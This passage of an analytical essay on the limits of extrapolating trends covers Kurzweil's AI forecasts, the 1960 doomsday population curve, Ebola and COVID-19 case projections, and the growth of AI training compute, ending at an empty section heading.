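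The charge fits Kurzweil only partly, because he gives a reason for the growth to continue: a new method will always replace an exhausted one. But this claim is itself an extrapolation from four changes of method in the history of computing. Hard disks are a counterexample, because their successor technology arrived more than a decade late.

In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brooks discusses Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Kurzweil holds a similar view and blames linear thinking for the long-run error. Contrary to this pattern, his own ten-year predictions did better than his twenty-year ones, and most of the failures came from expecting too much.

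Defenders of bold extrapolation can argue that cautious experts have often done worse. Kurzweil recalls that critics of the Human Genome Project calculated it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speeds of the time, yet it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The IEA's solar projections were also too cautious. But these cases are remembered because extrapolation succeeded, and a fair comparison would also include failed forecasts such as the 10 GHz processor and the 40-terabyte disk for $40.

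Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 now looks like his strongest. Metaculus, a forecasting website, in its list of questions on AGI (July 2026), put the first general AI system in October 2032, only three years after his date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong track records, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Its definition requires the AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but Kurzweil's own wording, "everything that any human being can do", is at least as demanding. He has kept to a date that many informed people now consider plausible, but it could still be decades too early.

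### Where the forecast becomes a vision

Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the Singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative". That is too sweeping for an argument that starts from real measurements, and it gives no way to tell which parts deserve the label. Five marks separate a forecast grounded in data from a vision that borrows a curve:

- a defined measure
- a rule for which data count
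- stated uncertainty
- an evidenced link from the measure to the outcome
- an observation that would count against the forecast

Computing speed per $1,000 is a defined measure, though Kurzweil changed the unit partway. From 2000 onwards, he counts the simpler calculations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. He estimated that this change brought his projected dates forward by about six years. Human-level intelligence is harder to define, and the overall "rate of progress" has no measure.

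His rule for which data count is looser. The 49 machines were "famous" ones, not the best available in each year. In 2001 he applied the law of accelerating returns to all technology, but by 2010 he had restricted it to information technologies. When critics asked why razors had not gained blades exponentially, he replied that shavers are "not (yet) an information technology". If a technology counts as an information technology only once it starts to grow exponentially, the law cannot be proved wrong.

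Kurzweil gave a date for brain-level hardware without a range. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a rough estimate of how wide that range should have been. With 34 years of yearly doublings and the volatility typical of such fast improvement, a 95% prediction interval for 2023 spans a factor of about 900 in either direction. At one doubling a year, that is about ten years either way, not counting the uncertainty about how much computing power is needed to match the brain.

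The link between cheaper computing and intelligence has better support now than in 2001, because AI systems have improved greatly as researchers trained them with more computing power. But this improvement doesn't show that human-level AI will arrive in 2029 in particular. The forecast that human intelligence will increase a billionfold after that still depends on the thought experiment about fast scientists.

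The hardware forecast can be refuted, since the formula requires computing per dollar to double every 11 months by 2023. At least one version of the 2029 forecast can be refuted too. In 2002 Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass a specified form of the Turing test, in which it must convince judges that it is human. For 2045 he predicts the Singularity, a change so rapid that it ruptures human history, but he gives no measurement that would establish whether it had happened, so a believer could keep postponing it indefinitely.

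## The 1960 forecast of infinite world population in 2026

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates and calculated that the population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Unlike Kurzweil's forecast of the Singularity, theirs concerned something people can count and named an exact day. That day has passed uneventfully, but the curve stayed close to the real population for more than thirty years after publication, long after the growth it described had begun to slow.

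### An equation with a date in it

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed to be copied from another. They then fitted this equation:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is nearly the simplest form of hyperbolic growth. In 1960, with 67 years left until the predicted infinity, the formula implied that the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that 17.

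The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average, and the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the data could not determine the exact day. The fitted date of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke.

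As a kind of backtest, von Foerster and his students claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the population figures available in their times. But they measured these errors from the date they had calculated themselves, not from an observed event. At best, the errors show that the fitted date was stable, which is a much weaker result than a successful forecast.

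They also argued that the extrapolation was short, because it went only 4% beyond the last observation. It was short in time, but on their curve the population would double infinitely many times in that 4%, after doubling about five times in the previous two thousand years.

### When the forecast failed

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population, in billions.

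| Year | Formula | Actual | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 55% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |

For three decades the formula slightly underestimated world population. The forecast and the actual population crossed around 1994, halfway between publication and the predicted doomsday. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that even then the population was ahead of the forecast. Ten years later the formula was clearly wrong, and by 2020 it was useless.

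*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the divergence much earlier, in the late 1970s. The growth rates explain how both dates can be right. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the formula, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 1.9% over the same years. Between 1974 and 1987 the population grew by only 1.7% a year, while the formula's rate kept rising to 2.5%. The acceleration had stopped by the mid-1970s, but the population had built up a lead over the curve that took another twenty years to disappear, so the forecast would still have seemed accurate in 1990 to anyone who compared only the totals.

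Refitting the curve also gave little warning. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) describes a 1975 recalculation that counted 54 years from 1972 and again arrived at 2026. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moves the date to about 2040 and matches the data up to 2000. The data could not determine the date, even assuming there was one. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000, and Yakovenko points out that each date gave a reasonable fit with a slightly different exponent, between 0.88 and 1.14.

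Yakovenko also questions whether a single hyperbola describes the whole two thousand years. In his fits, population followed a slower curve until about 1700 and then grew roughly four times as fast. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the trend that von Foerster and his students extended had lasted about 260 years by 1960.

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) applies the same procedure to estimates of world economic output from the year 1 to 1973. The resulting curve reaches infinity on Saturday 23 July 2005.

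### More people, more cooperation

Von Foerster and his students had a reason to expect acceleration. They accepted that crowding slows the growth of many species, such as fruit flies in milk bottles, whose numbers follow a logistic curve quite well. But people can communicate and form coalitions. In game theory terms, a population that cooperates closely enough becomes a single player against nature instead of many players competing with one another. More people could then mean better technology and living conditions, and so faster growth.

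They wrote this as

growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants. The fit gave a k of 0.99, so the growth rate was almost proportional to the population. A world of six billion would grow twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a world of three billion.

The good fit was weak evidence for this explanation. The 24 estimates contain no information about cooperation or technology, and any other cause of accelerating growth would have fit them equally well. The explanation also assumes that more people lead to better living conditions and that better conditions lead to faster population growth, and the second assumption turned out to be the weak one.

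### Warning, joke and objections

The subtitle of the 1960 paper makes the forecast conditional on humanity growing as it had for two millennia. The paper argued that people would not starve, because technology had always kept up with their numbers, but that they would eventually be "squeezed to death". It therefore seriously recommended that societies halve the birth rate and aim for just over two children per family. It called the mechanism needed to control population a "peoplo-stat", after the thermostat.

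The paper also contains plenty of jokes. Von Foerster and his students ran the equation backwards to date a lone "Adam" and got 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Their only regret about proposals to send surplus people into space was that the travellers could not have re-entry permits.

*Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, by the historian Alan MacEachern, uses von Foerster's papers to study his intentions. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly admitted that the article was partly a performance. When *Science* sent him a letter about it, he took it for criticism and wrote a withering reply, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was a joke. But he also wrote to a woman in Nova Scotia who had described the misery of unwanted pregnancies, and promised to support women's right to decide for themselves. MacEachern finds no sign that von Foerster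 wanted governments to use coercion.

Other letters were hostile. Mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote in *Science* two years later that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But the forecast's population totals stayed within about 12% of the actual figures for four decades.

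A better objection was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This rules out an infinite population but still allows one of about 120 billion, which the formula gives for 2025, when its doubling time reaches nine months. The birth rate sets a tighter limit. Even if every country had 50 births a year per 1,000 people, about as high as national rates go, and nobody ever died, the population would grow by only 5% a year. The formula's growth rate exceeds 5% from 2007 onwards, so a critic in 1960 could have shown that the formula had to fail by then, at a population of about nine billion. To show that it would fail sooner, the critic would have had to predict how many children people would want.

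### Why growth slowed

World population growth peaked at about 2.2% a year in the early 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Women had more than five children on average in the 1960s and 2.3 by 2024, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The average has fallen in poorer countries too. In Africa it has dropped from almost seven children in the 1970s to about four.

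Living standards and the number of people who could exchange ideas both kept rising during this time. In von Foerster's model, both should have sped up population growth. Better conditions kept more people alive, but prosperity, which had once helped populations grow faster, now usually went with smaller families. Parents whose children were likely to survive had less reason to have many, and contraception and schooling for girls gave women more choice.

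The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so the change that von Foerster and his students asked for has mostly happened. China's one-child policy was coercive, but fertility also fell in many countries that let parents decide how many children to have. There is little evidence that the paper influenced birth rates.

### A ceiling of 197 million Americans

Forty years earlier, two biologists at Johns Hopkins University had made the opposite mistake. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed (1920) fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910:

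N = 197.27 million / (1 + 67.3e^(−0.03134t))

with t in years after 1780. The curve has a ceiling of 197 million and an inflection point in 1914. Pearl and Reed concluded that the country had already passed its period of fastest growth, and thought it improbable that some new factor would speed growth up again.

| Year | Logistic forecast, millions | US census, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
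| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 |
| 2020 | 190 | 331 |

This forecast also did very well for thirty years. The postwar baby boom then pushed the population above the curve, and it passed the ceiling in the late 1960s. Immigration later added to the growth. Pearl and Reed had placed the inflection point only six years before they published, and the ceiling at a little less than twice the population at the time. Sandberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted logistic curves too early, so the ceiling may have reflected the date of the fit more than any limit on the number of Americans.

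The two forecasts made opposite assumptions about crowding. Each matched the data for about three decades, then failed within another one or two. Both treated the population as a single number whose future depends only on its past size.

### Counting births, deaths and ages

Modern demographers instead use the cohort-component method, which divides the population by age and sex. For each country, they start with the number of women and men of every age and estimate how many will survive another year. They multiply the number of women at each age by the birth rate for that age to estimate births, then add immigrants and subtract emigrants. They repeat these steps for each year of the projection and sum the results to get the total population.

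A curve fitted to total population does not account for age, yet two populations of the same size and fertility can move in opposite directions if their ages differ. Suppose two countries each have 60 million people. In the first, 30 million are under 30, 20 million are between 30 and 59, and 10 million are older. In the second, each group has 20 million. Everyone lives to 90, nobody migrates, and every couple has 1.5 children before the age of 30. After 30 years, the first country has 72.5 million people, because its large young generation has grown up and only 10 million old people have died, while the second has shrunk to 55 million.

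The effect is large. The Population Reference Bureau counts 121 countries and territories where fertility is at or below the level needed to replace the population, and expects 58 of them to have more people in 2050 than today, according to BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*. India and Mexico are among the 58 because about a quarter of their people are under 15.

According to IISD, the current United Nations projections use 1,910 censuses from 237 countries and areas. They show world population growing from 8.2 billion in 2024 to just under 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declining slightly. UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The 2019 edition projected no peak before 2100, and the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086.

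Comparing births with deaths can also show that a curve is wrong. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a formula that peaks and then declines, and predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. His formula is symmetrical around the date when the hyperbola would reach infinity, so it must peak on that date however many children people choose to have. Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* reports a United Nations projection of 132.5 million births for 2026. That is roughly twice the number of deaths, and closing the gap by 2030 would take a catastrophe or a collapse in births. The UN also estimates that the population is already around 8.3 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, although Yakovenko used slightly lower figures from the World Bank.

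The component method still needs extrapolation, because forecasters must assume how many children women will have. This assumption has fairly little effect on projections for the next twenty years or so, since nearly all the mothers are already alive, but it matters a great deal after that. Recent births have often been fewer than projected. Türkiye recorded 895,374 births in 2025, while the UN's projection for 2026 is above a million. China's population is 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026).

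The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick therefore expect population to peak at about nine billion in 2056, 28 years earlier than the UN does. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026) reports that they found fertility still falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any. Their projection differs from the UN's by only about a tenth in the 2050s. The disagreement is mainly about whether fertility will level off or keep falling, and population totals up to now cannot settle that.

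## Epidemics: Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

World population took more than thirty years to leave von Foerster's curve, because family size changes slowly. During an epidemic, people can change their behaviour within weeks, and a frightening forecast may be one reason they do. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a scenario with up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in two West African countries by January. The whole epidemic had fewer than 30,000 reported cases. In 2020, by contrast, many COVID-19 forecasts were far too low.

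### Why an epidemic starts exponentially

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone an infected person meets can still catch the disease. If each case infects R others on average, every generation of cases is R times as large as the one before. Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number. While R stays constant and above 1, cases grow exponentially, and if every generation takes the same time g,

doubling time = g × ln 2 / ln R

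Enanoria, Worden and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* that an epidemic cannot sustain itself when R is below 1.

Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV)*, estimated R at 1.59 in Liberia and found no decline by the end of August. With a generation time of 10 to 12 days, the formula gives a doubling time of 15 to 18 days, and reported cases there were doubling every 15 to 20 days.

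R, the average number of people each case infects, depends on people's behavior as well as on the virus. For Ebola, it depends on how soon patients are isolated, how many people touch them before then, and how families bury the dead, whose bodies remain infectious. Small changes in R compound quickly. Over twelve generations of infection, an R of 1.5 multiplies the number of new cases by about 130, while an R of 1.25 multiplies it by about 15. If R is 0.9, new cases fall by almost three quarters.

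### The scenario of 1.4 million cases

The CDC scenario comes from *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, in which Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues used a spreadsheet to model the outbreak in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The two countries had reported 2,914 cases by 31 August 2014, and the total was doubling about every 20 days. The model projected 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". Multiplying that figure by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases gave the 1.4 million that Sheridan (2014), in a news report, called the worst case.

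The factor of 2.5 was uncertain. Meltzer and colleagues compared the number of hospital beds their model predicted for 28 August with experts' estimates of the number in use. They applied the ratio from that one day to the whole period, while warning that underreporting could change over time.

Patients in the model were infectious for six days. A patient at home without isolation infected 0.3 people a day, or 1.8 in total. A patient in a treatment unit, or at home with precautions and a safe burial if they died, infected fewer than 0.2. In late August only about 18% of Liberian patients were in these safer settings, so R, the average number of people each patient infected, was about 1.5. On these numbers, R would fall below 1 once about half of patients were in the safer settings. At 70%, the target Meltzer and colleagues proposed, R would be about 0.65 and cases would fall roughly as fast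 as they had risen.

They modelled this outcome too. If 70% of patients were effectively isolated by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January, the date for which they had projected 1.4 million cases. They also estimated that new cases would peak at 1,335 a day if isolation began to increase on 23 September, and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later. The second peak is about three times the first, which is roughly the growth that a 20-day doubling time produces in 30 days.

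### Was it a failed forecast or a warning that worked?

CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) later compared the agency's scenario with reported cases. The table also includes two earlier checks by Meltzer and colleagues. None of the figures include the correction for underreporting.

| Country and date | Days after the last data | Scenario | Reported | Error of the scenario |
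|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 9 September | 11 | 2,618 | 2,407 | 9% too high |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September | 16 | 1,505 | 1,620 | 7% too low |
| Liberia, 27 December | 120 | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 times too high |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December | 121 | 7,600 | 9,409 | 19% too low |

The scenario failed badly as a forecast for Liberia. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) defends it as a projection of what could happen if nothing were done. Since then, health workers had opened treatment units, handed out home care kits and taught communities how to avoid infection. Meltzer and colleagues had already written in the original paper that the higher projections would become very unlikely as governments carried out the measures they had announced.

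A gloomy forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. Sandberg and colleagues call this the problem of self-defeating forecasts, and they count such a forecast as a success because forecasts are meant to improve decisions.

But the scenario cannot have caused the decline in Liberia. New cases there peaked at about 600 a week in mid-September, before CDC published the scenario on 23 September. Earlier warnings, local campaigns and the sight of neighbours dying may all have changed behaviour by then. The simulations in *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* suggest that the density of contacts through which the virus could spread fell by about 19% between the summer and late autumn. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the same simulations put R above 2.3 until mid-October, when Liberia's weekly cases were already past their peak.

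The scenario may still have helped by speeding up foreign aid, which arrived in time to matter in Sierra Leone, where cases peaked in November. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the scenario.

A fairer criticism is that the scenario extended too far. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that projections might be better limited to about three months, yet their projection of 1.4 million cases was for a date almost five months after their last data. Their assumption that nothing would change was already out of date for Liberia when they published it, although nobody could be sure of that yet. At the end of October, *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* (Shaman, Yang and Kandula, 2014) reported only some evidence of slowing there. Three weeks later, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen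 and colleagues, 2014) still found that different models gave different results for Liberia.

The CDC's next projection was much closer but again too high. In January 2015, its baseline projections for Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea totaled 29,600 reported cases by 20 March. The final count for the whole epidemic, which lasted into 2016, was a little over 28,600.

CDC faced the same difficulty in 2026, after the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species of Ebola with no approved vaccine. Mooring, Koval and colleagues projected only three months ahead in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026). According to News Ghana's *Ebola Could Hit 20,000 Cases as WHO Seeks US$518 Million* (2026), the projected chance of more than 20,000 cases was 65% if 20% of patients were isolated. Congo had confirmed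 7,890 cases by 23 September. That doesn't refute the projection, because more patients may have been isolated and some infections were never confirmed. But a probability tied to a stated level of isolation is easier to check than a single number that assumes nothing changes.

### The first COVID-19 error: expecting steady increases

Most people judge the growth of an epidemic by intuition rather than with a model. In the classic experiments on intuitions about exponential growth, reported in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly rising series of numbers. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

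*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020, when US COVID-19 cases were doubling every three days. The researchers first asked participants to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

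In another of the studies, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Over that period, cases would double five times, a 32-fold increase. Some participants had to estimate the number for every third day along the way, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number. They also supported social distancing more strongly. In the remaining study, a short written warning about the error had a similar effect on support. Unlike Wagenaar and Sagaria, Lammers and colleagues found that instruction helped, perhaps because participants were following the epidemic in the news and had a personal reason to understand it.

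Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether it matters how growth is described. During the lockdown of March 2020, 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, answered questions without calculators. The students, in four groups of 111 to 116, read about a country with 974 cases. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. They also considered measures that would slow growth to 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days.

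| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times | Share underestimating, rates / doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% / 67% |
| Cases avoided by the measures | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% / 87% |
| Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42% / 21% |
| Days gained by the measures | 50 | 60 | 50 | 44% / 36% |

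Doubling times clearly helped people predict the number of cases. The share who guessed too low fell by 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 34, but the median answer was still a quarter of the correct one. When people estimated the benefit of the measures, the share who guessed too low fell by only seven points, and the confidence interval includes zero.

Asking participants about time instead of cases made a bigger difference. The median answers were right or nearly right, and fewer than half the participants underestimated the growth, so the answers no longer leaned toward underestimation. "The measures gain us 50 days" is therefore a better explanation than "the measures prevent 985,000 cases". It is also easier to check, since the forecaster only has to multiply the number of doublings by the doubling time.

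### The second error: S-curves that ended the pandemic too soon

Professional forecasters knew that epidemics grow exponentially, but some predicted that growth would end too soon. *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used data up to 16 June 2020, when the world had reported 8.04 million cases, and predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October with 14.12 million cases in all.

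They first fitted a logistic curve to cumulative cases to find the date of fastest growth. If that date was still ahead, they set the ceiling on cases to the curve's value at three times the time it took to reach that date. If the date had already passed, they used the curve's value just 20 days after the latest data. They then entered the ceiling into Prophet, a forecasting program, which drew the rest of the curve. Prophet treated the ceiling as fixed, so it could not correct one that was too low.

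The reported total passed 14.12 million in July 2020, the month the paper came out. Sandberg and colleagues note that by September 2021 the total was at least ten times as high. The forecast had allowed for less than one more doubling, even though early data give little information about a ceiling. Wang and colleagues also concluded that the fastest growth was over in Brazil, Russia, India, Peru and Indonesia, but daily cases in India kept rising until September 2020.

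Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed a single complete logistic curve and that smaller peaks might follow. The assumption was more doubtful than this suggests, because an epidemic can slow down for two different reasons. The first is that it may run out of people to infect. In a population that mixes evenly, this happens once a fraction 1 − 1/R of people are immune, where R is the reproduction number without any precautions. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.28 for R, which gives 56% of the world's population, or more than four billion people.

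Their ceiling was less than 0.2% of the world's population. Even if the true number of infections was many times the reported one, most people would still have been uninfected. Growth could stop at that level only if precautions kept R below 1 everywhere, and people could abandon precautions at any time. A reassuring forecast might even encourage them to do so, which would make the forecast wrong.

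Tiwari, Kumar and Guleria (2020), in *Outbreak Trends of Coronavirus Disease–2019 in India*, had made a similar forecast in April. They based it on the pattern in China and predicted a peak in the second half of April, about 69,000 cases and control by the end of May. India passed 69,000 cases in May and eventually reported more than 40 million. China's cases had followed an S-curve closely because of its restrictions, not because of a property of the virus that would also hold in India.

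### Why nobody could date the turning point

These forecasts might have failed because of poor data or crude methods. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* that the problem goes deeper. They extended a standard epidemic model to include lockdowns. People who can catch the disease move into confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, so the share still exposed settles at p/(p + q). The epidemic declines only if

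R × p/(p + q) < 1

where R is again the reproduction number without precautions. This creates a threshold. Suppose R is 2.5. If 42% of people remain exposed, each case infects 1.05 others, and after ten generations new infections have risen by about 60%. If 38% remain exposed, each case infects 0.95 others and new infections have fallen by 40%. In the first days of a lockdown, growth slows sharply in both cases, and a difference of four percentage points in the share exposed is very hard to see in the data.

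Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data from the spring of 2020. They could not tell from the slowdown in new cases when the peak would come, or even whether the lockdown was strict enough to produce one. Possible futures stayed close together briefly and then diverged extremely fast. This also happened with error-free artificial data, and more data did not necessarily help. They concluded that forecasters can give probabilities for different outcomes but not a date for the peak.

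This result applies to an epidemic whose course depends on a balance between growth and control. Short-term forecasts can still be useful, since the epidemic's possible courses are similar at first.

### How far ahead was extrapolation useful?

The largest record of real-time forecasts comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from more than 90 research groups starting in April 2020. Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 models that regularly forecast deaths. The typical error 20 weeks ahead was three to five times the error one week ahead. A third of the models did no better than a simple baseline that held deaths at their latest level. A combination of all the forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Deaths are easier to forecast than infections over a few weeks, because most people who will die in that time are already infected.

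Weeks are a poor unit for comparing epidemics, however, because COVID-19 in March 2020 grew as much in three days as Ebola in Liberia did in more than two weeks. For the 2026 Congo outbreak, the error can also be measured in doublings. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026) fitted several curves to confirmed cases up to 14 July, when there were 2,073. The Gompertz curve, which begins to slow earlier than a logistic curve, fitted best.

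In their backtest, the forecast for 14 July was 6% too low when made six days before, 12% at 11 days, 22% at 17 days and 27% at 22 days. The simplest alternative, extending the latest growth rate in their published counts, would have been 5%, 3%, 7% and 15% too high from the same starting points (21 days instead of 22 for the longest). Cases took about three weeks to double over this period, so even the longest forecast covered slightly less than one doubling.

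Beyond that, both methods failed. The next table starts from 14 July. The exponential continues the growth of the preceding six days, with a doubling time of 29 days. The straight line, a scenario by Mwenebitu and colleagues, adds 47.6 cases a day, the average for the first half of July. The later counts come from The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026), IBTimes Australia's *Congo's Confirmed Ebola Cases Surpass 9,000 as Bundibugyo Strain Spreads* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*.

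| Date in 2026 | Doublings ahead, on the exponential | Exponential | Straight line | Gompertz curve | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 2.5 | 11,600 | 5,500 | 3,300 | 7,890 |
| 11 October | 3.1 | 18,000 | 6,300 | 3,400 | 9,066 |
| 26 November | 4.7 | 55,000 | 8,500 | 3,500 | 12,021 |

The Gompertz curve had a ceiling of about 3,500, and Mwenebitu and colleagues warned against treating that ceiling as the epidemic's final size. When they loosened a constraint on a related curve, that curve fitted the data better and its ceiling rose to more than 24,000.

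The straight line came closest, though it was about 30% too low throughout. Growth had become roughly linear by November, with 400 to 500 new cases a week, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Health workers had stopped rapid transmission in most of the places where the outbreak began, but the virus kept spreading to new areas. The national total combined local epidemics at different stages, and nothing in the July data showed that they would roughly balance.

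In these Ebola outbreaks, extending the current growth rate was accurate to within about 15% for up to one doubling. In Congo, the projection was about 50% too high after two and a half doublings and twice the actual number after three. In Liberia, it was 28 times the actual number after six to eight doublings. Cases doubled every two to three weeks in Liberia and every three to four in Congo, so the method was useful for most of a month at best. US COVID-19 cases were doubling every three days in March 2020, so the same limit of one doubling would have allowed forecasts only about three days ahead.

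## Computing power for AI training: a trend measured in 2018 and what followed

In 2018 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published a trend in the amount of computation used to train the largest AI systems. The amount was doubling so quickly that a forecast five and a half years ahead would have covered 19 doublings, whereas extending the growth rate of an epidemic was useful for about one. Growth soon fell below the 2018 pace, though it has remained exponential. Forecasters could have used simple arithmetic about cost to anticipate that the original pace would not last.

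### Fifteen systems and a doubling time of 3.4 months

Training a neural network takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which researchers call its training compute. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated this number for 15 systems. The earliest was AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012 that made large neural networks popular. The latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play Go and other board games. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail for an estimate.

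The 2018 analysis measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Training AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much. The best-fitting exponential doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase from 2012 to 2018.

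Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years if companies had enough economic incentive, because developers could buy more chips and better ones were coming. They expected cost and physics to end it eventually, but wrote that past trends could not show when. They concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

### Nineteen doublings to GPT-4

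AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017 and took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations to train. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, 65 months later. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have grown about 550,000-fold, to 8 × 10^28 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25, so the extrapolation is about 4,000 times too high. Epoch AI rates its estimate as low-precision because OpenAI has not published the figure, but even a threefold error would leave the extrapolation more than 1,000 times too high.

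The size of the forecast error depends heavily on the starting point. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended OpenAI's fitted line instead of starting from AlphaGo Zero, its most extreme system. Their line reaches just over a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021. Continued to March 2023, it gives about 1.7 × 10^27 operations, 80 times too high. AlphaGo Zero was about 50 times above the line, so a forecast that starts from it is about 50 times higher still.

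It also affected how people judged the trend at the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about a fifth of the compute that the line predicted, and Lohn and Musser considered the trend more or less intact until then. If compute had followed the trend from AlphaGo Zero onward, it would have grown about 600-fold by then. Another researcher, Alex Lyzhov, calculated that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and argued that growth had stalled.

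### Why the early pace could not last

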